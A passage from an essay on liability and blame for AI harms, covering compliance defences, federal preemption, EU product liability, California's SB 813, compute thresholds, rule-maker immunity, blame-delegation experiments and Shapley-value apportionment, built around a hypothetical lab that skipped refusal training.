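The next two cases are closer to the rational-response defence, because in both the government gave carmakers a choice and a victim said the carmaker had chosen badly. Alexis Geier crashed a 1987 Honda that had seat belts but no airbag. Federal rules required some form of automatic protection in only 10% of that year's cars and let manufacturers choose which kind. The Department of Transportation wanted manufacturers to introduce a mix of devices gradually, partly to learn which worked best and partly to avoid a public backlash. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the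 Court held by 5 votes to 4 that a duty to install airbags would have obstructed this plan.

Thanh Williamson died in a 2002 collision while wearing a lap belt in the middle row of a Mazda minivan. Two relatives wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. Federal rules had let Mazda install either type in her seat. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Supreme Court unanimously let her family's claim proceed because giving manufacturers that choice wasn't an important regulatory goal. The Department of Transportation had left the choice open mainly because it thought requiring the better belt in those seats wouldn't be cost-effective. The Court said that treating every such judgement as a ban on lawsuits would turn minimum standards into maximum ones.

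A federal rule that exempted smaller AI models to spare their developers paperwork would be more like Mazda's choice of belts. A lab that used the exemption to skip safety training could argue that the regulator allowed this, but not that the regulator wanted it. The lab would have a better case if the regulator had asked developers to try different safeguards so that it could compare the results.

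Mazda could still have argued at trial that the department's judgement about costs showed the lap belt was reasonable. On Geistfeld's account, the family could have replied that the department considered the question in 1989 and that costs had changed by the time Mazda built the van. He thinks the compliance defence would usually defeat any claim that a court would otherwise find impliedly preempted, but unlike preemption, it lets the victim show that the regulator's decision is out of date.

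### Federal preemption of state AI laws

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no statute overriding state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from a budget bill that would have blocked those laws for ten years. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state laws.

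In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation and are therefore preempted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, says the Commission has no such power. No court has settled the matter. Colorado replaced its AI Act, the main target, in May, before any judge had ruled on the challenges.

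Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on a House proposal from June, whose two sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that the act covers developers training models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The only public version of the revision mentioned earlier, which would spare stricter state laws, is an outline that one sponsor, Lori Trahan, released in November.

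The bill's prospects are uncertain. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and take control in January. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* describes governors from both parties asking Congress to let states keep regulating how people use AI while the federal government handles national and international risks.

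Even if the FRONTIER Act passed, it probably wouldn't protect developers from negligence suits in general. Its current version preserves laws that apply to everyone, and negligence law seems to be one of them. But *Geier* makes this less certain, because the car-safety statute in that case also preserved liability under ordinary state law, and the Court still found that the lawsuit conflicted with the department's plan.

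### The European defence for legal requirements

Victims don't have to prove carelessness under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after December 9, 2026. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Victims must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, whether or not they bought the product. If a victim shows that the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective, which has an effect similar to negligence per se. The company can rebut this presumption by proving that the product wasn't defective.

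A company can escape liability if it proves that the defect was "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". The words "due to" mean that the legal requirement must have caused the defect, so showing that the product was legal isn't enough.

If a law ordered a lab to delete its user logs within a day, and the deletion made its product unsafe, the lab could invoke the European defence by arguing that the law required the defect. The hospital lab couldn't, because no law required it to skip safety training, and the threshold only made the training more expensive. A lab that ignored a danger because no rule mentioned it would have an even weaker case. As worded, the defence doesn't cover conduct that a rule rewarded or failed to forbid, though no court has yet applied it to AI.

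The hospital patients' families would still have to show that helping criminals made the model defective, which courts may find hard to decide. If the families succeeded, the gang's part in the attack wouldn't reduce what the lab owed them, though the lab might try to recover money from the gang.

### How California's certification shield shrank

California came closer to protecting compliant developers from lawsuits. SB 813, rewritten as an AI bill in March 2025, would have let the attorney general authorise private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification at the time of an injury would have been a complete defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

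The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called the bill's protection from lawsuits "near total immunity". In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but puts its vehicles on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the system's developer.

After the committee objected, the bill's author agreed to a weaker version in which a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care, but the victim could rebut this with evidence. The presumption protected only the developer, not other companies using the model. The bill went to the Senate Appropriations Committee, whose *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) summarised the new version. According to BillTrack50, a committee held the bill back that May.

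Legislators removed the presumption when they rewrote the bill in January 2026, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show. The new version proposed a state commission on AI standards. By June, that commission was to write both minimum and more demanding standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The committee's summary of the June bill doesn't mention how an audit affects lawsuits, so legislators seem to have added that clause later.

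SB 813, as Newsom signed it on September 9, provides that an audit under an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). This is close to the ordinary rule that compliance is evidence of care. Mondaq calls the provision's exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

An audit could also help the victim. The clause applies to the performance of an audit, whatever the result. If the auditor found a serious weakness and the developer ignored it, the report would help show negligence. Under the law, a company also isn't liable merely for failing to meet a standard, so victims couldn't use that failure alone to establish negligence per se.

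Much will depend on what the auditor examined. The law defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A developer might pass because it published its framework and reported incidents on time. That would say little about whether it should have trained its model to refuse requests from hackers. (AB 316, another California law, restricts a different defence, that the AI acted autonomously.)

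### Arguments for a stronger defence

One argument for giving compliance more weight is that regulators know more than juries. A 1991 American Law Institute study favoured a broader defence for this reason. Regulators have specialist staff and can consider everyone a product affects, while a jury sees one injured person and may underestimate the benefits to others. If juries demand too much, companies may withdraw useful products. Critics also find it inconsistent that courts defer to a legislature when a company breaks its rules but not when the company obeys them.

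A stronger defence would also be more predictable for companies. Two juries can now reach opposite conclusions about the same safeguard, years after a lab decided not to use it. Businesses make a similar complaint about differing state laws. In Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, warns that inconsistent requirements are especially expensive for small businesses. His group estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through higher tax revenue. The estimate depends on the group's assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

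Supporters of SB 813 hoped that protection from lawsuits would reward developers for meeting demanding voluntary standards. This aim is reasonable, since a lab may not pay for certification if it gets nothing in return. But the Senate Judiciary Committee suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough of a reward.

### Arguments against it

The argument from expertise works only if the experts have considered the danger in question. Geistfeld tests it on prescription drugs, where the case for deferring to regulators should be strongest because the industry is so heavily regulated. Yet the FDA oversees about $1 trillion in consumer products, and a 2007 report by one of its own advisory groups found serious scientific deficiencies at the agency. If the FDA can't examine every risk, California can hardly do so for AI with an auditing system it is still setting up.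 Geistfeld also answers the charge of inconsistency by arguing that courts accept the legislature's decision in both situations, but that setting a minimum requirement doesn't imply a company need do no more.

A strong defence would also discourage companies from looking for new dangers. The Senate Judiciary Committee shared van der Merwe and colleagues' worry that protected developers would have little reason to exceed the standard, and added that companies using certified models would have a reason not to investigate them. Certifiers competing for customers might also lower their standards. California never tried this system, so these are predictions, but they fit evidence from Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their auditors, who often reported false results.

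Lawsuits can reveal dangers that regulators missed, because victims' lawyers can demand internal documents. Geistfeld cites a federal court that quoted a description of lawyers and their clients as "drug safety researchers of last resort". Dismissing a case early because the developer has a certificate would remove that source of information. It would also leave the victims to bear their own losses, even if the certificate turned out to be worthless.

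Legislatures can compromise, as Colorado's did by presuming that a product isn't defective if it complied with a government safety rule, but letting the victim prove otherwise. Geistfeld sees this as a different guess about how thoroughly regulators usually do their work. That guess seems too optimistic for AI at present. A narrow defence would be safer. It would protect a developer that showed a regulator its test results, proposed a safeguard and obtained a reasoned decision that the safeguard wasn't worth its cost, but not a developer that kept its results to itself.

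### Legal fault and moral blame

A finding of negligence is good evidence that a developer did wrong. The court has heard both sides, often with access to internal documents, and has judged whether the developer gave enough weight to other people's safety. But a negligent developer isn't necessarily blameworthy, because negligence law applies an objective standard. A learner driver who does her best but hits a cyclist may be negligent, though people would blame her less than an experienced driver who was reading his messages. A three-person start-up might likewise miss a danger that any competent lab would have found.

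Punitive damages are closer to moral blame because they depend on what the company knew and how it responded. Strict liability is much weaker evidence of blame, since a company may have to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution. Legal duties can also fall on the wrong company. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that placing the whole burden on one firm in an AI supply chain doesn't match moral responsibility, because that firm must then answer for matters it neither knew about nor controlled.

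A developer's victory in court may not show whether it behaved well. The Supreme Court dismissed Riegel's claims without deciding whether his catheter was badly designed. A victory under Geistfeld's version of the compliance defence is better evidence of innocence, because the court has found that a public body considered the same risk and reasonably decided against the safeguard. But a company that had hidden a relevant test result from the regulator would still be to blame.

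The hospital lab might win for a reason unrelated to its conduct, even though its managers ignored their own staff's warning. If the families could show only a 40% chance that refusal training would have stopped the gang, they would fail to prove causation.

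## What rule-makers answer for

If the patients' families lost their case against the hospital lab, they might turn to California's legislature, which set the threshold and decided that later training counts toward it. The legislators could reply that they wrote a rule about disclosure and never told anyone to skip safety training, and that the lab's managers decided how to respond to the rule. Whether this is a good reply depends on when people share responsibility for what others freely do.

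### When a free choice breaks the causal chain

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of this question in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They observed that people looking for the cause of a harm trace it back through ordinary events but usually stop at a free, deliberate and informed human act. In one of their examples, a man throws a lit cigarette into bracken. If a breeze spreads the flames to a forest, he caused the forest fire. If the flames are dying out when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused it. An act isn't free in this sense if it is done under duress or by mistake. Neither exception covers the lab's managers, who knew about the danger and could afford to remove it.

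On its own, this principle would protect the lab too, since the gang also acted freely. But Hart and Honoré accepted that someone can be responsible for giving another person the opportunity to do harm. In an English case from 1948, a decorator went out for wallpaper and left his client's front door unlocked, and a thief stole some jewellery. The court made the decorator pay because theft was the very thing he should have guarded against. A developer that fails to stop its model from helping hackers is in a similar position.

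Hart and Honoré also accepted that someone can be responsible for giving another person a reason to act, for example through a bribe, a threat or a lie. A threshold gives a lab a reason to skip training by making it more expensive. But someone who offers a bribe normally wants the other person to act on it, whereas the legislators didn't want labs to skip safety work. On their account, the legislature probably shares responsibility for the lab's choice only if it had a duty to guard against that choice, as the decorator had a duty to lock the door.

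Joel Feinberg argued in *Causing Voluntary Actions* that one person can cause another's fully voluntary act. He held that the more we could have expected an act, voluntary or not, the less it breaks the causal chain. His view applies well to incentives. A finance minister who raises the tobacco tax takes credit when fewer people smoke, although each smoker who quits does so freely. She is then also responsible for the smuggling she had reason to expect.

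Feinberg's criticism seems right, but it shows only that rule-makers can be among the causes of what firms do. An engineer who designs a motorway can predict that some people will die on it and may still have done nothing wrong. The fact that the legislature is a cause also does not make the lab any less of one.

### Conditions for blaming a rule-maker

A rule-maker deserves blame for a firm's bad response to a rule only if it could have foreseen the response, a better rule was available, and it had the power and time to adopt that better rule. Similarly, a firm deserves blame only if it knew what it was doing and had a fair chance to do better.

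A rule that removes one bad incentive still has to be better overall than the rule it replaces. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to exempt refusal training from the compute count. Each lab that skips this training because it counts adds $40 million in expected harm. The exemption would cost $3 million a year in audits and add $15 million a year in expected harm by letting some labs pass off capability training as safety training. With these downsides totaling $18 million a year, the exemption is worthwhile if more than 0.45 labs a year would otherwise skip refusal training. If the regulator expects this to happen once in ten years, the existing rule causes $4 million in expected harm a year and is reasonable. If the regulator expects one case a year, the rule causes $40 million in expected harm a year and should be changed.

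A rule-maker can be responsible for how firms respond to a rule without having predicted the exact response. A legislature that knows firms will try to stay below a threshold should consider all the ways they could do so, including the dangerous ones. It is harder to blame a regulator that learned of a problem last month and needs six months to amend the rule. Responsibility also depends on what each body has the power to change, so an agency that can adjust the threshold but not the statute isn't to blame for the statute.

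### Published warnings about compute thresholds

Rule-makers have had clear warnings about compute thresholds since 2024. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argued that poorly specified rules for counting compute left many loopholes that developers could easily exploit. She cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. She complained that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations over some other number.

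Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, a Canadian AI developer. That July, Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) warned that developers might "game compute thresholds rather than meaningfully address risks". Cohere sells AI models, so it has an interest in criticising rules on them. But its warning was specific enough for a legislature to check, and the claim that firms respond to a costly threshold hardly depends on trusting Cohere.

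In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) replied that Hooker's essay lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. They considered training compute relatively hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it will generally get a less capable and therefore less risky model. This is a good argument about the main training run, but it fails for safety training, where using less compute can leave the model more dangerous.

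Heim and Koessler nevertheless recommended that regulators count only the compute used in the main training run and leave out fine-tuning and other later training, which would have removed the incentive in the hospital case. They recommended this for reasons unrelated to labs skipping safety work. They pointed out that research on how capability grows with compute covers only the main run, that later training usually adds about 1% to the total (14% in the largest typical case they knew of), and that developers repeat it too often to keep measuring it. But by the estimates they cite, later improvements can raise a model's capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so a rule that ignores them may miss some dangerous models.

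None of these writers predicted that a lab would drop its refusal training to stay below a threshold. Casper and colleagues came closest in 2025 by proposing that pure safety work not count toward the threshold. A careful legislator could have worked out the rest from the rule itself, since it counts all later training and imposes all the duties at the threshold.

Who should have known depends on the dates. The EU's legislators had approved the AI Act by May 2024, so Hooker's July 2024 essay came too late to influence their choice of 10²⁵. But it appeared a year before developers' duties began, so the European Commission had time to consider it. California's legislators had more warning, because Newsom signed SB 53 fourteen months after the essay came out.

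### The power to amend the European threshold

The EU's legislators expected the AI Act's numerical thresholds to become outdated. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, under Article 51(3) the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend them. A delegated act lets the Commission change details of a law without repeating the whole legislative process. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that such an act does not need a full vote of approval in the European Parliament, although Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object. The legislators' reason, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 173*, was to let the Commission adapt the framework where necessary.

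The word "shall" obliges the Commission to amend the thresholds, but only "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". The article contains no formula or deadline. Heim and Koessler add that it isn't obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. As engineers learn to train capable models with less compute, the Commission would have to lower the threshold to keep catching equally capable models. But the same progress puts more small companies above any given threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

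Changing the threshold wouldn't remove the incentive to skip safety training. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶, a lab at 9.2 × 10²⁴ could run its safety round without crossing it, but a lab at 9.2 × 10²⁵ would face the same jump in duties. The Commission could do more by changing which training counts toward the total. Its counting guidelines are its own and non-binding, so it can revise them without a delegated act. The Act's recitals also give it some room, because they describe the total as covering activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model". The Commission could fairly read this as excluding training that only makes a model refuse criminal requests.

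The Commission can also make staying below the threshold less rewarding by designating smaller models. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. Labs would gain little by dropping safety training if they expected the Commission to designate models whose developers had done so.

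Hooker instead proposed a threshold that adjusts itself. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several risk measures and examine the top 5% to 10%. She compared this with the EU's poverty line, which is 60% of the median income and so rises with wages. As with the moving threshold described earlier, a lab would find it hard to stop just below the line, but it could still try to score low on whatever the index measured.

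### What changed by late 2026

The Commission had not changed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold by the autumn of 2026. *Beyond Training*, a paper from September 2026, lists it as in force and notes that it does not count the compute used to run a model.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model. Its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. New York amended its RAISE Act before it took effect, and Colorado replaced its AI law.

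The EU did delay other parts of the AI Act. According to the National Law Review, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Developers of general-purpose models must therefore comply before many of the downstream firms that build on their models. Laufer and colleagues warn about the opposite arrangement, in which a minimum safety standard applies only to downstream firms. The delay shows that the EU's legislators could amend the Act within two years when they wanted to.

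The Commission has therefore had the power to revise its counting rules and more than two years to consider the warnings. Whether it was wrong not to revise them depends on how many labs respond badly to them, and nobody has documented a case. On the figures above, leaving the rules alone would be reasonable if such cases are rare. Not checking the training plans of developers near the threshold would be much harder to defend.

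### Excuses that rule-makers can offer

A rule-maker that chose badly may plead uncertainty. Hooker partly supports this plea by showing how poorly researchers predict which abilities a model will gain from more compute. Their forecasts work best for how well a model predicts text, which is a poor guide to whether it can help someone break into a hospital's network. Uncertainty is a good excuse for choosing the wrong number, but not for the jump in duties, which anyone can see from the text of the rule. The excuse also weakens with time, because a regulator that never reviews its threshold can no more plead ignorance than a lab that never tests its model. Heim and Koessler thought US officials should review their threshold at least every couple of months. That may be too much to expect of a legislature, but a yearly review is reasonable.

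Regulators' lack of technical expertise is a more serious problem. Hooker describes a severe shortage of technical staff in government, and LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) called the Commission under-resourced. The workload is also growing. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. An agency with too few engineers to study them all may deserve sympathy, but the legislature that sets its budget has less of an excuse, much like a start-up that plans its spending as if every safety test will go well.

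Rule-makers also depend on developers for information. A lab may share only the test results that help its case, and the regulator usually can't see the rest. If a lab hid the result that would have led to a better rule, the regulator has a very good excuse and the lab is more to blame. But a regulator is careless if it accepts a company's estimate without checking it while the company is lobbying on the same rule. It also doesn't need secret data to notice that a threshold makes the last round of training expensive.

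Finally, a state may fear that developers will leave if it regulates them strictly. This fear needs the same evidence as a lab's claim that its rivals would take its customers. Moving a laboratory wouldn't avoid the EU's or New York's duties, which also cover models trained elsewhere. A developer could still keep its model out of a strict market, and legislators may reasonably fear that. That fear might explain why a legislature required too little, but not why it penalised a safety measure by continuing to count safety training, since an exemption would make compliance cheaper for developers.

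### Why courts rarely make rule-makers pay

Rule-makers will seldom have to compensate anyone, even when they have no excuse. In the United States, people can sue the federal government for negligence only because Congress allowed it in 1946, and Congress excluded claims based on an official's "discretionary function". Two Supreme Court cases define this exception.

In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), Kevan Berkovitz's parents sued after he caught polio from an oral vaccine at two months old. They said federal officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving required test data and had approved a batch that failed to meet safety standards. The Court said a judge should first ask whether the official had a choice. If a rule prescribed exactly what to do, the discretionary function exception doesn't apply. If the official had a choice, the judge should ask whether it was the kind that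 involves public policy. The Court let the case proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory test.

In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled for the government. Federal regulators had advised a troubled Texas savings bank on its managers and daily business. Its largest shareholder, Thomas Gaubert, blamed them for its losses and sued for $100 million. The Court held that the discretionary function exception covers everyday supervision as well as high-level planning. It also said that when a regulation gives officials discretion, courts should presume they used it for reasons of policy.

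A federal agency that chose an AI threshold would be making the kind of policy choice the exception protects. An agency that missed a mandatory step would have less protection, though the victim would still have to show that state law would hold a private person liable for something similar. California's legislature has even more protection, because the state's Government Code provides that a public body isn't liable for an injury caused by adopting or failing to adopt a law, and legislators are personally immune for how they vote.

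European law is slightly more generous to victims. In *Francovich* (1991), Italy had failed to carry out an EU directive that guaranteed workers some of their unpaid wages if their employer went bankrupt. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state must compensate people for such a failure if the directive was meant to give them rights, its text makes clear what those rights are, and the failure caused their loss. In later cases where the state had discretion, the Court also required a "sufficiently serious" breach, meaning that the state had manifestly and gravely exceeded the limits of that discretion.

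*Francovich* concerns national governments, so a claim over the compute threshold would be against the EU itself, under a similar test. A victim would have to show that the Commission gravely exceeded its discretion by not amending the threshold, which it must amend only "when necessary". She would also have to show that Article 51(3) was meant to give rights to people like her, and she seems unlikely to succeed on either point.

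There are good reasons for these limits. Judges are badly placed to weigh the interests of hospitals, researchers and developers against one another. Officials who feared lawsuits might refuse to write any new rule, and taxpayers would pay the damages. These are reasons not to make the state pay, but they don't show that its decision was right. A developer can still truthfully say that a legislature was partly to blame, even if no court would hold the legislature liable.

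### What political accountability adds

Legislators and voters can hold rule-makers accountable, in Bovens's sense, for decisions that courts won't review. A committee can summon officials and ask why refusal training counts toward a threshold. Voters can replace legislators, and the European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote.

Voters choose a party for its position on taxes, schools and much else, and few will ever hear of a counting rule. By the time a rule contributes to a disaster, the people who wrote it may have retired. Some victims may also live abroad, where they can't vote against anyone responsible. For example, a patient in India whose hospital loses its records because of an American model can't vote in California.

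Legislators can also make themselves harder to blame by delegating decisions. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who argued that legislators give an agency a broad mandate partly to disguise their own responsibility for what it later decides. The EU's legislators had a good reason to let the Commission update the threshold, since the technology changes quickly, but the arrangement also lets each institution blame the other if nobody updates it.

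### Experiments on passing on a harmful choice

Bartling and Fischbacher tested whether people who pass on a harmful choice also pass on the blame. They recruited 920 students in Zurich for seven versions of a game, 144 of them for the main version. The students played in groups of four: player A, player B and two receivers. Each group had 20 points to share, each worth about $2.40. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, and an unfair one gave A and B 9 each and the receivers 1 each. A could choose a split or hand the choice to B, who then had to make it. The computer picked one receiver, who could give up a point to take away up to seven from the others.

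The table shows how many points receivers took on average after an unfair split.

| How the unfair split came about | Taken from A | Taken from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| A handed the choice to B, who chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A left the choice to a die with a 40% chance of being unfair | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| A could only be fair or hand over the choice, and B was unfair | 1.53 | 2.85 |
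| A handed the choice to B, who was unfair, averaged over ten rounds | 0.86 | 3.09 |

A avoided more than two-thirds of the punishment by handing over the choice. Players seemed to understand this, since 56% of those in A's position handed it over when receivers could punish, compared with 17% when receivers couldn't. Handing over the choice was also the most profitable option, with an expected 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one. Receivers punished in much the same way over ten rounds, even as players in A's position handed over the choice more often.

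Bartling and Fischbacher explain the pattern with a measure of responsibility. Let *p* be the chance of an unfair split before anyone acts, and *q* the chance once A has handed the choice to B. If B then chooses the unfair split, the chance rises to 1. When *q* is at least *p*, the two players' shares of the increase are

A: (*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

B: (1 − *q*) / (1 − *p*).

In the main version, students expected 34% of those in B's position to choose the unfair split. That was hardly more than the chance of an unfair split before A acted, so A's share was 2% and B's was 98%. In the version where A couldn't choose the unfair split directly, handing over the choice raised that chance by more, and A's share was 20%. This measure predicted punishment better than the inequality of the result or the unkindness of the act. It also agrees with Feinberg, because A's share grows as B's unfair choice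 becomes more predictable.

Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, gave the person at the start of the chain more control. This player could either keep money instead of sharing it with a poorer recipient, or take money from an intermediary, who then had less to share. An observer could punish only the first player. Observers punished players less even for taking the full $10, which left the intermediary nothing to share, than for keeping $10 from the recipient directly. The effect appeared even when the intermediary was completely passive. According to the appendix, subjects played four periods, one in each of the four roles, so they also saw the game from the recipient's side.

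Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman extended the Zurich design in 2013 with $20 to divide. The first player could divide the money herself or pass the decision to an intermediary who could choose only between two unfair divisions. Recipients still punished the first player less when she used the intermediary, and she earned more. They punished the intermediary more when she passed him the decision than when she made an unfair choice herself, although he had no fair option. This extra punishment disappeared when he could only start a random draw.

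Not all the evidence supports this. In the first experiment of *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), participants read about an oil spill in which one company had made the decisions about a faulty rig and another had installed it, and they held the first company more responsible. People seem to blame whoever appears to have chosen the harm. That probably explains the difference, since the installer was carrying out the other company's decision and the students in B's position were making their own.

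### How far the laboratory resembles regulation

These experiments resemble regulation in that one party arranges the situation, another makes the harmful choice, and other people suffer for it. The experiments suggest that the public will tend to blame the firm, even when a rule-maker set up the choice badly. A rule-maker might then escape fair criticism, as the player in Oexl and Grossman's game did by using someone who had no fair option.

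A rule-maker's position is very different from that of the Zurich player who handed over the choice, though. That player gained from an unfair result, while a legislator normally gains nothing when a lab skips safety training. The player also gave away a decision that had been his, whereas labs were already deciding how to train their models before any threshold existed. And a threshold changes the lab's payoffs, while the player didn't change the other player's, so the rule-maker has more influence over the choice than any of the Zurich students had.

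The students acting as receivers also saw who had chosen what, but hospital patients are unlikely to learn that a counting rule affected a lab's training schedule. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability* adds that these games measure immoral conduct only indirectly, because they treat an unequal split of money as immoral. Keeping 9 points instead of 5 is much less serious than leaving a model able to shut down a hospital, and people might be less willing to excuse either party when someone dies.

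The experiments measure how people punish, not who deserves punishment. Recipients who punished a powerless intermediary were probably being unfair to him. Public blame of the lab therefore doesn't show that the legislature was blameless.

The version with the die is the most useful for judging the rational-response defence, because a developer that says it merely responded to its payoffs is describing itself as something like the die, which turns a person's decision into a result without deciding anything itself. When players used the die, receivers took 2.98 points from them, more than twice as much as when they used another person. If labs worked that way, a rule-maker would deserve a similarly large share of the blame. But unlike a die, the lab's managers could have chosen to run the training round.

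## Dividing responsibility between firms and rule-makers

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman argued in a 1985 article, *Sharing Responsibility*, that one person's responsibility for an outcome doesn't shrink merely because someone else is responsible too. If the hospital lab and California's legislature both deserve blame for the two deaths, then on his view they aren't dividing a fixed amount of it, and the lab can't reduce its own blame merely by assigning some to the legislature.

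A standard legal example supports the view that blame is not a fixed amount to be divided. Rosaria and Vincenzo camp separately in a dry forest and go to bed without putting out their campfires. The fires spread, merge and destroy a hunting lodge that either fire would have destroyed alone. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, point out that the usual legal test of causation would clear both campers, since the lodge would still have burned without either one of the fires. That can't be right, because Rosaria was exactly as careless as she would have been if Vincenzo had stayed at home. For the same reason, his carelessness shouldn't reduce her blame, but if they had to share a fixed amount, it would halve her share. With ten such campers, each would bear only a tenth of the blame, although all ten did the same thing.

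Compensation does have a fixed total. If the lodge was worth $1 million, its owner should receive $1 million altogether, not $1 million from each camper. Leaving punitive damages aside, whatever Vincenzo pays reduces what Rosaria owes.

A rule-maker can still make a firm less blameworthy by changing what the firm knows or how hard it is to do the right thing. Suppose a state inspector had studied the hospital lab's tests and wrongly assured its managers that the model couldn't help intruders. The managers would be less to blame for skipping the training, because they would have had good reason to think the model was safe. A hidden fault in their testing software would have excused them just as much, even though software can't be blamed. The threshold gave them no such excuse, so the lab's blame stays the same even if the legislature is also to blame.

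### Who pays how much

Courts put numbers on fault because they have to decide who pays. Under comparative fault, a jury gives each party a percentage after comparing how badly each behaved and how much its conduct contributed to the injury. In a 1991 California case, a man attacked a customer outside a bar. The jury put 75% of the fault on the attacker, 20% on the bar for poor security and 5% on the customer. These percentages compare the parties with one another, so the bar's 20% doesn't show that its security was only slightly careless. The same bar might have received 50% if the attacker had been less vicious.

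Courts also need a rule for wrongdoers who can't or won't pay. Under several liability, each party pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the whole sum from any one party, which may then try to recover the others' shares. Since 1986, California has used joint and several liability for financial losses, such as medical bills and lost income, and several liability for non-financial losses, such as pain and grief.

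Suppose the hospital patients' families prove that the lab was negligent. They have lost $6 million in income and other financial support, and a jury values their other losses at $4 million. The jury assigns 75% of the fault to the gang and 25% to the lab, and the police never find the gang.

| Rule | Lab pays | Families go without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several liability | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
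| Joint and several liability | $10 million | Nothing |
| California's mixture | $7 million | $3 million |

The lab's conduct is the same in every row, so the amount it pays is a poor measure of its blame. Joint and several liability makes a careless firm bear the risk that a worse wrongdoer will disappear, because otherwise the victims would bear it.

The legislature's immunity would have a similar effect. A jury probably couldn't assign the legislature any share of the fault, because passing a law isn't a legal wrong that a jury can weigh. The lab might then have to pay for harm that a fair observer would trace partly to the legislature. The lab could reasonably complain about how much it had to pay, but not that the court had blamed it for the legislature's mistake.

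Courts can often divide responsibility more precisely by first separating out the harm that only one party caused. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2022) describes an English case in which Mrs Webb, an employee of Barclays Bank, fell on the bank's badly maintained forecourt. Doctors then negligently advised her to have her leg amputated. The bank settled with her for £165,953 and claimed part of it back from the hospital trust. The Court of Appeal left the bank to pay the £53,945 for the fall itself. It assigned 25% of the remaining £112,008, which was for the amputation, to the bank and 75% to the trust, so the bank bore £81,947 in total and the trust £84,006.

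### Averaging over every order

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a general method for such divisions in 1953. Each party's share, called the Shapley value, is the amount it adds when the parties join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

Suppose a firm releases a badly secured model under a weak rule, causing 100 units of harm. Under a strong rule, inspectors would have caught most of the problem and the harm would have been 20. If the firm had acted safely, there would have been no harm even under the weak rule. The two parties can be added to the calculation in only two orders, with either the rule-maker or the firm first.

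| Order | Firm adds | Rule-maker adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm, then rule-maker | 20 | 80 |
| Rule-maker, then firm | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 60 | 40 |

The firm takes the 20 it would have caused alone, and the two split the remaining 80 equally, so the firm's share is 60 and the rule-maker's is 40. Whenever a weak rule does no harm by itself, this method gives the firm at least half of the total.

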